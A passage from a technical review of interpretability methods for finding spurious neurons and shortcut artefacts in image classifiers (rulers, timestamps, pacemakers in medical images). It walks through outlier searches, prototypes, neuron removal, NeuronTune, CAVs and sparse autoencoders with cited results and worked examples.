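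The cases also show that the search can miss many neurons. LOF flagged only neuron 154 out of the seven neurons in ResNet18's watermark group. Missing the other six did little harm, because the analysts looked at neuron 154's neighbours. If LOF had missed neuron 154 too, the analysts would have had no reason from the list to look at that group.

### Artefacts in medical networks

Pahde and colleagues tried the search on medical networks, where they already knew many of the artefacts and had inserted some themselves. The melanoma search had found neurons for rulers, white hair and a bluish tint.

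They used relevance profiles for the other diagnoses and datasets. One dataset consists of images from inside the digestive tract, some of which show the tube of the instrument. The results varied:

| Images and class | Artefact | Neurons on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Skin, ordinary mole | Rulers, white hair, band-aids | Isolated |
| Skin, benign keratosis | Rulers, light reflections | Isolated |
| Skin, melanoma | Black microscope circle, inserted in 20% of images | Large isolated group |
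| Digestive tract, disease | Timestamp, inserted in 10% of images | Together, but not clearly isolated |
| Digestive tract, no disease | Instrument tube | Together, but not clearly isolated |
| Chest X-ray, enlarged heart | Pacemaker | Isolated |
| Chest X-ray, enlarged heart | Brightness, raised in 10% of images | No visible group |
| Heart recording, thickened heart muscle | Constant signal, inserted in 50% of recordings | Conflicting descriptions |

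Pahde and colleagues describe neurons 125 and 180 as outliers in their detailed results for the heart recordings. In their main results, however, they write that the inserted signal may not be clearly detectable as an outlier concept.

They attribute the harder cases partly to how much the artefact dominates what the network has learned. But the microscope circle appeared in a larger share of its class than the timestamp did, and the circle's neurons still stood out. So an artefact's frequency alone doesn't determine whether the search will find it. The networks and layers also differed, so the table can't show which factor mattered most.

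The brightness shift was difficult for another reason. It was hard to see even in the neurons' example images. A person can notice a ruler in a single photograph, but may need to compare a set of X-rays with normal ones to notice that the set is slightly too bright.

These experiments don't give a false-alarm rate either, because Pahde and colleagues highlight the groups that match artefacts but don't count how many other isolated neurons were valid.

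### Prototypes of prediction strategies

PCX, which clusters images instead of neurons, can find artefacts whose neurons do not stand out. It works as follows:

1. For each image of the class, compute the relevance of every neuron in the layer, max-pooled to one number. This gives a vector r for each image, which is one row of R.
2. Fit a Gaussian mixture model to these vectors. It describes them as a combination of K overlapping clouds:

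p(r) = Σ_k π_k N(r; μ_k, Σ_k)

Here π_k is the share of images in cloud k, μ_k is its centre and Σ_k describes its spread.

3. Treat each centre μ_k as a prototype, a typical way for the network to arrive at this class.
4. For each prototype, show a few typical images and the neurons with the highest average relevance.

An invented example for diseased images of the digestive tract might give these prototypes:

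| Prototype | Share of images | Relevance of polyp neuron | Relevance of inflammation neuron | Relevance of timestamp neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 10% | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Prototype 3 reveals the shortcut because the timestamp accounts for most of the score and all the prototype's typical images contain one. This works even if the timestamp neuron is close to other neurons and images with timestamps are common. If half the images had timestamps, prototype 3 would have a larger share.

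In the real network, one prototype did consist of images with the inserted timestamp, and neurons 499 and 910 were highly relevant to it. PCX also found a prototype for the instrument tube and one for the signal in the heart recordings. For the brightened X-rays, it led to neurons 89 and 143, which had not stood out on the map. The brightness is easier to notice when comparing images of different prototypes than when looking at the images of one neuron.

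PCX can miss an artefact that contributes to every prototype. For X-rays of enlarged hearts, no prototype clearly represented pacemakers, but neuron 436 was highly relevant in every prototype. This neuron seems to respond to pacemakers and similar objects. The neuron map had isolated a group of pacemaker neurons, so it was more useful than PCX in this case.

In a vision transformer trained on images of the digestive tract, PCX found only prototypes that differed in clinically valid features. Pahde and colleagues don't say clearly whether this was the network they had trained with timestamps. If it was, PCX missed a serious shortcut, since adding timestamps to all test images cut that network's accuracy from 93% to 42%.

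A person still has to interpret the prototypes. One prototype for ordinary moles relied on neurons for red skin, and PCX can't determine whether red skin is a legitimate reason for that diagnosis.

### Looking at inputs and adding the artefact

The easiest way to check a flagged neuron is to look at the images that activate it most, or those on which it is most relevant. These images often suggest a concept, but they can mislead when they share several features or when the dataset lacks the right concept.

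A probe set tests the suggestion by changing one feature and keeping everything else the same, and it works best with a suitable control. The AUC of 0.94 for neuron 154 shows that Chinese characters activate it, but part of its response might be to small, high-contrast shapes in general. Adding scribbles the same size as the characters to another set of copies would test this.

AUC can also underestimate an effect. Suppose a neuron's activations on three photographs are 1, 5 and 9, and a watermark raises each by 1, to 2, 6 and 10. The watermark affects every photograph, but the AUC is only 0.67 because it compares each watermarked image with all the unmarked ones, and the activations vary more between scenes than they do with the watermark. Comparing each photograph with its own watermarked copy would show the effect.

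A probe set could help determine whether a neuron that responds to a bluish tint in melanoma photographs is detecting an artefact or a medical sign. The medical sign, a blue-white veil, covers part of a lesion, while a tint from the camera also covers the surrounding skin. An auditor could tint the whole photograph in one set of copies and only part of the lesion in another. If the neuron responded equally to both, its response would not distinguish a veil from a camera tint, and the auditor would have to treat the neuron as a mixture.

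A neuron's response to the artefact doesn't prove that the network uses it as a shortcut, since later layers may ignore that response. The next check is therefore to remove the neuron and see what changes.

### Removing neurons: the "fishing" case

A study of satellite images in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) shows that removing neurons can be informative, but that it is easy to read too much into the results. The paper's method, Describe-and-Dissect, labels a neuron in three steps. One model captions the images that activate the neuron most strongly, a language model summarises the captions into several candidate labels, and an image generator makes new pictures for each candidate. The final choice depends mainly on which candidate's pictures activate the neuron most.

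Bai and colleagues applied the method to a ResNet50 trained on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images with ten classes of land cover, such as forest, river and highway. The most common label in its last block was "fishing", given to 41.65% of the neurons. Removing these neurons left the average accuracy at 95.26%. Removing the 29.74% of neurons labelled "pink" or "purple" cut it to 24.33%, and accuracy fell to 0% for six of the ten classes, including forest and pasture.

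Bai and colleagues conclude that the fishing neurons are irrelevant to the task. This seems right. Accuracy stayed exactly the same in every class, which is stronger evidence than the average alone. The neurons probably don't activate on satellite images. The fishing label could have come from everyday photographs, because Bai and colleagues described the neurons using ImageNet and another general collection as well as EuroSAT. The neurons would then be unused for this task, rather than rare or a shortcut.

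Bai and colleagues also conclude that pink and purple are spuriously correlated with several classes, but the evidence for this is weaker. The drop in accuracy shows that the network uses these neurons, but accuracy would also have dropped if the neurons detected a valid feature that the method had labelled badly. Some of the damage may also come from removing so many neurons at once without retraining. Removing an equally large random group for comparison would help to separate these explanations, but they don't report doing so for this network.

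Ordinary test data can't settle the question, because a shortcut improves accuracy there as long as the correlation holds. The auditor also needs a test set in which the artefact no longer goes with one class:

| Neuron | Effect of removal with the correlation intact | Effect of removal with the correlation broken |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and used | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| Spurious and used | Accuracy usually falls | Accuracy rises |
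| Unused | No change | No change |
| Used, but with duplicates | Little change | Little change |

Only the test with the broken correlation distinguishes a valid neuron from a spurious one. Neither test distinguishes an unused neuron from one with duplicates, so it's worth removing a flagged neuron's close neighbours along with it.

### Breaking the correlation

Pahde and colleagues broke the correlation by inserting the artefact into test images of every class. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the affected diagnosis that the network labelled with it. Each table cell gives the value on clean test data, then the value with the artefact in every image or recording.

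| Inserted artefact | Network | Accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope circle | ResNet50 | 87%, 28% | 2%, 85% |
| Timestamp | ResNet50 | 97%, 60% | 2%, 48% |
| Brightness | VGG16 | 83%, 52% | 7%, 58% |
| Signal in heart recordings | XResNet50 | 96%, 94% | 0%, 43% |

All four networks had learned the shortcut, including the one for heart recordings, whose accuracy barely changed. That network predicts 23 conditions, so the large error in one of them had little effect on the average. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would probably have missed the shortcut.

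This test measures the whole network's dependence on an artefact. To learn how much a particular neuron contributes, the auditor can remove it and repeat the test. If accuracy recovers, the network relied on that neuron for much of the shortcut. If it doesn't, the neuron may still be spurious, but other neurons may also contribute to the shortcut. For example, a skin-lesion classifier remained sensitive to artefacts after Dreyer and colleagues removed 40 artefact neurons.

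The test also requires the auditor to know the artefact and insert it convincingly. Pasting in a timestamp is easy, but adding a bluish tint or a ruler is harder, and an unrealistic edit can lower accuracy just because the image looks strange. Adding a harmless object of similar size would give a baseline for this effect.

Someone who knows the subject still has to judge the results of these checks. Experiments can show that a network uses red skin to recognise moles, but a dermatologist has to say whether it should. A channel can also be spurious for one class and legitimate for another, like the ImageNet channel that picked up watermarks for mops and whiskers for pumas, so anyone calling a channel spurious should name the class.

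### Starting from the network's mistakes

Another way to find spurious neurons is to look for those that are most active when the network is wrong. *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) develops a method based on this idea. It needs class labels, but no one has to name the artefact or mark which images contain it.

NeuronTune works on the layer just before the output. For each neuron i and class y, it computes a score from images of that class:

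δ(i, y) = median activation on misclassified images − median activation on correctly classified images

Zheng and colleagues treat a neuron as biased if its score is above 0 for any class. They set the activations of all biased neurons to zero and retrain the output layer on equal numbers of images from each class.

Take a network that classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds and has learned to rely on the background. It mostly misclassifies waterbirds on land. Invented medians for the waterbird class might be these:

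| Neuron responds to | Median when correct | Median when wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 5 | 1 | −4 |
| Land | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Webbed feet | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The land neuron gets a positive score for the waterbird class, but the water neuron gets one only for the landbird class, where most of the errors are birds in front of water. NeuronTune therefore removes both background neurons and keeps the one for webbed feet.

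Zheng and colleagues justify the score with a simplified linear model. Suppose the bird contributes c to a neuron's activation, and the background adds s when it fits the class and subtracts s when it doesn't. If the network is right in the first case and wrong in the second, the score is (c − s) − (c + s) = −2s. The bird's contribution cancels out, so the score depends only on the background.

They measured success by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and spurious feature that the network handles worst, such as waterbirds on land. They also tested retraining the output layer on balanced classes without removing any neurons:

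| Dataset and spurious feature | Ordinary training | Balanced retraining only | NeuronTune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background | 72.6% | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| CelebA (blond hair), gender | 47.2% | 53.9% | 83.1% |
| MultiNLI (logical relation of two sentences), negation | 67.9% | 63.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments), mentions of demographic groups | 57.4% | 81.5% | 82.4% |

Removing the neurons made a large difference on CelebA and a clear one on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On CivilComments, almost all of the improvement came from balanced retraining.

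The neurons have to be switched off completely. In a version of the CelebA experiment that used half of the validation data for retraining, Zheng and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 87.3% when they set the biased activations to zero, but only 71.5% when they reduced them to a fifth. A likely reason is that retraining can undo a partial reduction by multiplying the neuron's outgoing weight by five.

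Unlike an outlier search, NeuronTune doesn't need the spurious neurons to be isolated, so thirty duplicates are no harder to find than one. But it needs images on which the shortcut leads to a mistake, and the network should not have been trained on them. When Zheng and colleagues computed the scores from training images, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was only 58.5%.

For example, Nauta and colleagues found the coloured patches in the skin-lesion archive only in benign images. If the validation images came from the same archive, none of the melanomas would have a patch, so a patch could never cause a missed melanoma during validation. A neuron that responded only to patches would not activate on any melanoma, and its score for that class would be 0. Among benign images, the network would tend to be right when a patch was present, so the neuron's score would be 0 or negative. NeuronTune would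 therefore keep the neuron, whereas an outlier search might flag it.

The score can also flag a valid neuron. Suppose most melanomas are dark and the network recognises them easily, while a few are pale and the network often misses them. A neuron that correctly detects pale melanomas would be more active on the missed cases than on the recognised ones, so its score would be positive. The argument from the linear model fails here because c differs between correct and wrong predictions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a biased neuron doesn't necessarily encode only spurious features, but their method removes it anyway.

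### The cost of deleting a valid neuron

If an auditor deletes a rare valid neuron by mistake, the usual measure of performance may not show it. Bai and colleagues give an example from Tile2Vec, a network that turns aerial photographs into vectors for recognising crops and other land cover. They grouped neurons with similar descriptions, deleted those whose concept no other neuron shared, and trained a new classifier on the vectors. When they deleted 59% of the neurons in one layer this way, accuracy rose from 71.6% to 72.0%, whereas deleting random neurons lowered it to 70.0%.

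Bai and colleagues call the deleted neurons uninterpretable, but their rule for selecting them closely resembles the definition of a rare neuron. The result suggests that these neurons contributed little to average accuracy, but they may still have mattered for uncommon classes. Images of water and wetlands made up about 0.275% of the dataset, so the classifier could have failed on all of them and lost less than 0.3 percentage points of average accuracy.

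The same danger applies to a broader precaution, deleting every neuron that the network doesn't use on a set of clean images. An auditor could then remove shortcuts without knowing what they are. If none of the clean images contains a band-aid, the band-aid neuron will have no relevance on them and will be deleted, along with any other neuron the network doesn't use on them.

A neuron for an uncommon medical sign can look just as unused. If a sign appears in a share q of melanomas, the probability that none of n clean melanoma images shows it is (1 − q)^n. For a sign in 1% of melanomas, this is 37% with 100 images and 5% with 300. Removing the neuron would then make the network lose the ability to recognise the sign, and a test set of similar size might not reveal the loss. A neuron that detects an artefact nobody noticed in the "clean" images would remain.

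Pahde and colleagues warn that removing a bias can also damage valid concepts entangled with it. Even when the overall result is good, some performance may be lost. With NeuronTune, average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 94.4% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 92.0% on CelebA. That loss may be acceptable when the network was failing badly on one group, but in a medical network it matters which patients account for it.

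Before deleting a neuron, an auditor should collect images of the uncommon signs and diagnoses the neuron might help the network recognise, and test the network on them separately. If there are too few images for a meaningful test, it's safer to keep the neuron and retrain the network on images in which the suspected artefact appears equally often in every class.

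## Concepts spread across neurons or across the image

A distance search treats each neuron as having its own concept, so it can miss an artefact that the network represents with a combination of neurons. It also usually pools each neuron's activation map to one number, which discards where in the image the neuron responded. As a result, it can miss an artefact that is recognisable only by its position or extent.

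### A spurious direction in two ordinary neurons

In an invented layer, neurons 1 and 2 both respond to irregular streaks, but neuron 1 is polysemantic and also responds weakly to band-aids:

| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma with faint streaks | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Melanoma with clear streaks | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Melanoma with strong streaks | 5 | 5 | 0 |
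| Harmless mole beside a band-aid | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Harmless mole, nothing else in view | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cosine distance between the two neurons is only 0.04, and the three images that activate each most strongly show streaks. An auditor would overlook them, and an engineer might consider one redundant. But the difference between their activations responds only to the band-aid. A later layer that gives the neurons weights of 1 and −1 could use this difference as a shortcut to the answer "mole".

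A weighted combination of neurons is a direction in the layer's activation space, here (1, −1). This direction's profile, in the last column of the table, is at distance 1 from neuron 2 and 0.73 from neuron 1. The direction could therefore stand out on a map of directions even though neither neuron stands out on a map of neurons.

Relevance profiles would only partly solve this. They would put the two neurons far apart if these weights led directly to the mole score, but the images on which neuron 1 is most relevant would still show streaks.

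If a network encodes more concepts than it has neurons, an idea known as superposition, we should expect polysemantic neurons. A layer with m neurons can have only m directions at right angles to each other, so the extra concepts need directions that overlap. For example, two neurons could represent three concepts with directions 120 degrees apart. At least two of the three concepts would then affect each neuron.

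When one of these concepts is present at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along the other two. A ReLU in the next layer can turn the −0.5 into 0. But when two concepts are present together, each lowers the other's reading to 0.5. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together.

### Finding artefact images with a direction or a neuron

To obtain a CAV, an analyst collects images with and without a concept, fits a linear classifier to the layer's activations and uses the classifier's weights as the direction h. The score of a new image is the weighted sum of its activations a:

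score = h · a

A single neuron is the special case in which h has a 1 for that neuron and 0 for all others. Pahde and colleagues compared single neurons with CAVs as ways to find medical images with a known artefact. They fitted the CAVs to max-pooled activations, used validation images to select the best neuron in each layer, and tested both methods on unseen images.

They report AUC and average precision. Average precision is the mean, over all artefact images in the ranked list, of the share of images up to and including that one that contain the artefact. It is stricter than AUC when artefacts are rare. If 10 of 1,000 images contain an artefact and all ten rank just below 50 clean images, the AUC is 0.95 but the average precision is only 0.10.

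The table shows average precision after each of ResNet50's four blocks. Each cell gives the value for the CAV, then for the best neuron.

| Layer | Band-aid | Ruler | Microscope circle | Timestamp | Pacemaker | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 1.00, 0.85 | 0.87, 0.24 | 0.92, 0.17 | 0.87, 0.82 | 0.26, 0.13 | 1.00, 0.73 |
| Block 2 | 1.00, 0.89 | 0.90, 0.52 | 0.91, 0.29 | 0.87, 0.85 | 0.75, 0.22 | 1.00, 0.59 |
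| Block 3 | 1.00, 0.90 | 0.92, 0.70 | 0.86, 0.26 | 0.96, 0.83 | 0.83, 0.20 | 1.00, 0.92 |
| Block 4 | 1.00, 0.86 | 0.88, 0.65 | 0.91, 0.54 | 0.94, 0.88 | 0.77, 0.95 | 1.00, 0.90 |

Averaged over the six artefacts, the CAV's lead shrinks from 0.33 after the first block (0.82 against 0.49) to 0.12 after the last (0.92 against 0.80). This is another reason to search for outlier neurons in late layers.

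Pahde and colleagues also tested four layers of VGG16 and the last layer of a vision transformer. Across all nine layers and six artefacts, the CAV had higher average precision than the neuron in 50 of 54 comparisons, lower in three and equal in one. The neuron's largest advantage was for timestamps in VGG16's last convolutional layer, where it scored 0.83 and the CAV scored 0.43. The CAV could have put all its weight on that neuron, so the classifier failed to find the better direction.

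The neurons for the microscope circle formed a large isolated group on the map of melanoma relevances after block 3, but the best single neuron there had an average precision of only 0.26. A group of neurons can therefore reveal an artefact even if none of them reliably identifies the images that contain it.

The gap is largest for brightness. After VGG16's fourth convolutional layer, the CAV reached 0.97 and the best neuron 0.04. Such a gap can arise when many neurons each respond weakly. Suppose an artefact raises the activation of each of 512 neurons by a tenth of its standard deviation, and the activations are otherwise independent and normally distributed. Any one neuron then has an AUC of only 0.53. The sum of all 512 has an AUC of 0.95, because the shifts add up faster than the random variation.

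A CAV can also outperform a single neuron by cancelling out something else the neuron responds to. In the table of two neurons, the band-aid affects only neuron 1, but streaks affect that neuron more, so it ranks the band-aid photograph fourth. The direction (1, −1) ranks the photograph first because subtracting neuron 2 cancels the effect of the streaks. A neuron with a large weight in a CAV therefore doesn't necessarily respond to the concept.

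Pahde and colleagues recommend a Pattern-CAV for describing how a concept affects the layer. With yes-or-no labels, it is the average activation on images with the concept minus the average on images without it. If streaks were equally common in both groups, the Pattern-CAV for band-aids would point along neuron 1 alone. The classifier's direction would still be better for finding the band-aid images.

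Both kinds of CAV need labelled images, which an outlier search can supply. Pahde and colleagues propose starting with a few images from an outlier cluster and fitting a CAV. They then inspect the unlabelled images with the highest scores, correct their labels and fit the CAV again. Some of the highest-scoring images without a ruler or pacemaker label did contain the artefact, so the retrieval figures for real artefacts may be slightly too low.

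### Predictive neurons that are not unique

Even if a few neurons predict something well, that doesn't show that the information is located in them. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) examined a claim that a handful of neurons in language models are associated with hallucinations, which are false statements that the model presents as fact.

They had Gemma 3 4B answer each question ten times and kept only the questions it answered correctly either every time or never. They measured how much each of the model's 348,160 feed-forward neurons contributed to its layer's output. They then trained a classifier to predict hallucinations from these contributions, using an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the weights and sets most of them to zero. The neurons with non-zero weights were the "hallucination neurons".

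Prediction worked well on biomedical questions (BioASQ), with an AUC of 0.97, but poorly on general web questions (NQ-Open), at 0.63. Trivia questions (TriviaQA) were in between, at about 0.81. Cavus and colleagues then ran three checks on the selected neurons:

| Questions | Neurons selected | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Average overlap between repeated selections | Share also chosen with an L2 penalty |
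|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

They resampled the training data five times to repeat the selection. The overlap between two selections is the number of neurons they share, divided by the number of distinct neurons across both. Two selections of eight neurons that share five contain 11 distinct neurons, so their overlap is 5/11, or 0.45.

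The low agreement follows from how the penalties treat duplicates. Suppose two neurons are identical and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on them. The L1 penalty is 1 whether the weights are (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5), so small chance differences in the sample can decide which neuron the classifier keeps. The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 for (1, 0) but 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so it spreads the weight over both neurons.

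The neurons selected for BioASQ and NQ-Open did not overlap, but the classifier trained on NQ-Open still reached an AUC of 0.81 on BioASQ, so different neurons apparently carried much of the same information. Cavus and colleagues don't report how many unselected neurons also have a highly correlated partner, so the 19 of 22 may be typical of the model.

They also switched off the nine neurons selected in another run on TriviaQA, which lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers also lowered it, to 48.2%, although they describe the effect as one that random neurons do not reproduce. The selected neurons therefore lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point more than the random ones.

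If a selected neuron has close neighbours in the distance matrix D, an analyst should treat it as one representative of the group and include the neighbours in removal tests. This won't catch information spread across neurons that aren't close to each other, such as the diffused redundancy in image classifiers.

### Measuring distances between directions

The distance search can use directions instead of neurons. If each column of a matrix V holds the weights of one direction, multiplying the profile matrix A by V gives a matrix AV whose columns are the directions' profiles. The rest of the procedure stays the same. Pahde and colleagues describe this extension, but their outlier searches use neurons.

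Suitable directions are hard to find without knowing the artefact. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) explain that looking at one neuron's preferred images can be insufficient or misleading, because some neurons respond to diverse images and neurons often fire together to represent a concept.

Dey and colleagues looked for attributes that explain how a whole group of neurons responds. For example, the angle of an edge is the shared attribute when one filter may prefer vertical edges and another diagonal ones. They recorded activations on about a million ImageNet images, extracted directions from them, and generated pictures for a series of points along each direction to see what changed.

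The test case was an artificial bank of 28 edge filters that differed in frequency, angle and phase (whether the edge goes from dark to light or light to dark). Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent, recovered all three attributes. PCA missed the angle, and two other methods recovered none of the three.

In the first two layers of Inception V1, ICA with 16 directions found all seven attributes that Dey and colleagues expected, including four colour contrasts. However, these expectations came from earlier inspection of the same network's neurons, and the researchers judged whether the pictures matched themselves, which they acknowledge risks confirmation bias. Interpreting one direction took about two minutes, so a layer with 512 directions would take about 17 hours. They did not test later layers, where medical artefacts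 are more likely to matter.

PCA can also lose a spurious direction because that direction explains little of the variance. In the table of two neurons, the second principal component is approximately 0.77 times neuron 1 minus 0.64 times neuron 2. Its value is 1.5 on the band-aid photograph and at most 0.7 on the others, so it partly isolates the artefact. But it explains less than 4% of the variance, so an analyst who kept only the largest component would discard it.

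PCA and ICA also create a problem for some distances. Both normally produce directions whose values are uncorrelated over the dataset used to find them, so every pair has the same Pearson distance on that dataset (about 0.71), and no direction can be an outlier. The analyst needs a distance that this construction doesn't fix, such as one based on relevance or on the content of the images that activate each direction most strongly.

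### Splitting a neuron by what feeds it

A polysemantic neuron may respond to two concepts because two different groups of lower-layer neurons activate it. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, use this to split the neuron into "virtual" neurons:

1. Collect the 100 images that activate the neuron most.
2. For each image, calculate how much each neuron i in the layer below contributes to the activation A_k of the chosen neuron k. The contribution is R_i = A_i × ∂A_k/∂A_i, the lower neuron's activation times the effect of a small change in it.
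3. Divide the images into groups with similar contributions, using k-means clustering. Each group's centre defines a virtual neuron.
4. Assign a new image to the virtual neuron with the nearest centre.

Suppose neuron k responds to a blue-white veil through a lower neuron for haze, and to band-aids through a lower neuron for straight edges. These lower neurons' contributions to k might be (5, 0) on veil photographs and (0, 5) on band-aid photographs, so clustering by contribution separates the two kinds easily. Hair might activate a third lower neuron on some photographs of both kinds. If that neuron isn't connected to k, it contributes nothing, but clustering by activation could still group the photographs by hair.

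Dreyer and colleagues found a similar problem in real networks. One neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, but activations also reflected whether the image contained aeroplanes or boats. Contributions agreed better than activations with CLIP's similarity scores for the relevant parts of the images.

PURE split neurons in ImageNet classifiers into separate concepts, such as dogs and mazes, or lipstick and boars. It separated the images better than clustering activations did, as measured with CLIP, and almost as well as clustering DINOv2 embeddings of the cropped images. This evaluation relies on CLIP's distances reflecting human judgement, which Dreyer and colleagues did not test with people.

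The virtual neurons could replace the original neuron in a distance matrix. In the first invented table, a neuron with an activation of 5 on both the veil and the band-aid photographs was 0.29 from each of the pure neurons. PURE could split it into two virtual neurons, one with an activation of 5 only on the veil and the other with an activation of 5 only on the band-aid. Each would be at distance 0 from the corresponding pure neuron.

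But PURE needs the number of clusters in advance, and k-means splits a neuron even if it has only one concept, so splitting every neuron could fill the layer with artificial near-duplicates. PURE can also miss a weak second concept that never appears among the 100 images that activate the neuron most strongly. And it doesn't combine neurons, so it can't recover a concept that exists only as a pattern across many of them.

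### Using the latents of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE learns a whole set of directions at once, usually more than the layer has neurons. Each latent i has an encoder direction e_i, which detects something in the activations a, and a decoder direction d_i, which describes what the latent adds back:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · a + c_i)

reconstruction = b + Σ_i f_i d_i

The c_i and b are learned constants. Training makes the reconstruction close to a while keeping most of the latent activations f_i at zero.

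An SAE with two latents would be enough for the table of two neurons. The streaks latent has the encoder (0, 1) and the decoder (1, 1). The band-aid latent has the encoder (1, −1) and the decoder (1, 0). On the band-aid photograph, only the band-aid latent fires, with an activation of 2, and the reconstruction is (2, 0), which matches the two neurons' original activations.

Whether two latents are similar depends on what we compare. The cosine distance between these two is 1.71 for their encoders, 0.29 for their decoders and 1 for their activations over the photographs.

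*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues for comparing decoders when looking for redundancy, because the need for sparsity shapes encoder directions more than their meaning does. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* compares latents from two SAEs for GPT-2 and reports that, for similar latents, decoder similarity closely tracks how often they fire together. Decoder similarity also takes much less compute to measure. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise recommends decoder similarity for detecting duplicates, with joint activation as additional evidence.

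The comparisons can disagree badly for latents that very rarely fire. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted latents from a one-layer language model. Most latents in their widest SAEs fired extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning. Neel Nanda (not the Nanda who tested random subsets of neurons) found the same kind of latents when he replicated the work in 2023. His main finding, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) confirms, was that these latents had almost identical encoder directions but decoder directions that looked random.

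In Nanda's SAE, about 60% of the latents belonged to this group, and 97.5% of those had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average encoder. A second SAE with a different random seed produced nearly the same direction. Comparing encoders would suggest that more than half the dictionary is redundant, while comparing decoders would suggest thousands of unrelated concepts for the same latents.

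Anthropic thinks neither is true. In its preliminary account, these latents never learned a useful decoder direction. Whenever one of them fired, training pushed it to fire less, which removed its weights on most neurons. The remaining weights were on neurons that are always slightly active. Because the SAE subtracted a constant from its input, these weights acted as an extra negative constant that kept the latent off. This account is a good reason not to assume that rarely active latents represent rare concepts.

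Nanda's other latents give some evidence of how widely a network spreads its concepts. For about 92% of them, the ten neurons with the largest decoder weights accounted for less than 35% of the total squared weight. About 4% were concentrated on one neuron. Noise in the SAE may make the directions look more spread out than they are, but a search over individual neurons would probably still miss many of these concepts.

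### How the dictionary changes the result

A latent that never fires is dead, and the number of dead latents depends heavily on the network. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs with identical settings on GPT-2 and on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of molecules. Almost no latents were dead for GPT-2, but 72% were for AlphaFold3.

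The paper attributes the difference to a few activations that are far from zero on average. At the start of training, a latent whose encoder points away from the average activation can receive a negative input on every example. It then never fires, so it gets no training signal. If 70% of the latents in a dictionary of 32,000 are dead, at most 9,600 concepts can have their own latent.

The number of latents counted as dead also depends on how long the analyst waits for them to fire. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts a latent as dead after 10,000 training steps without activity, which cover between 10 and 50 million tokens (words or parts of words). It warns that checking a single batch often marks rare but meaningful latents as dead. A latent that fires once per million tokens has a 99.6% chance of not firing in a batch of 4,096 tokens.

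In a weather model, sparser SAEs took much longer to bring their dead latents back into use, and some never fully did, according to *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025). A missing latent may therefore result more from the SAE's settings than from the network.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reviews evidence that many of the latents added by enlarging a dictionary are narrower versions of existing ones. A general latent can also stop firing on cases that a narrower latent covers, a problem known as absorption. For example, a latent for numbers may no longer fire on dates once a separate date latent exists. Other latents combine concepts that often occur together.

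Splitting affects an outlier search because it changes how many close neighbours a latent has. For the same network, a small dictionary might have a single, isolated band-aid latent, while a larger dictionary could have separate latents for blue, pink and round band-aids. If these latents have similar profiles, they would lower each other's LOF scores, just as duplicate neurons do.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds can recover substantially different latents. An SAE can separate concepts that individual neurons mix, but much of what it finds depends on the choice of dictionary. An auditor should therefore repeat the search with other seeds and dictionary sizes, and check whether each flagged latent has a counterpart with a similar decoder direction in the other dictionaries. A latent that appears in only one dictionary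 may still be real, but it needs stronger evidence from tests on the network itself.

### Artefacts with and without a fixed place

Melanoma photographs show how much SpRAy depends on an artefact's position. When Pahde and colleagues applied it to pixel heatmaps, photographs with the black microscope border, which hardly changes place, formed an outlier cluster. Photographs with rulers were scattered across the map and formed a cluster only when the researchers compared max-pooled relevances of hidden neurons instead.

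Suppose a ruler runs along the top of one photograph and down the left side of another. If the relevant pixels do not overlap, the cosine distance between the heatmaps is 1, the same as for two photographs with nothing in common. In a hidden layer, a single neuron that responds to rulers could have a relevance of 5 on both photographs. If no other neuron contributed, the distance between the photographs in that layer would be 0.

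A CAV can also show where an artefact is. Pahde and colleagues multiplied each neuron's activation by its weight in the CAV and used LRP to pass these values back to the pixels. They compared the resulting heatmaps with masks that marked the inserted artefacts, and measured overlap by dividing the area that the heatmap and mask share by the total area they cover together.

For timestamps, the best overlap was 0.68 in ResNet50 and 0.60 in VGG16. For the microscope circle, it never exceeded 0.16, although up to 55% of the relevance fell inside the mask. The overlap was low because the networks responded only to the circle's border, while the mask covered the whole black area. If a border makes up 15% of a mask, even a perfect heatmap of the border has an overlap of only 0.15.

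The layer that is best for finding images with an artefact may not be the best for locating the artefact in them. In VGG16, the fourth convolutional layer ranked timestamp images best, with an average precision of 0.85, but had the worst overlap, 0.26. The tenth had the best overlap but a lower average precision, 0.74.

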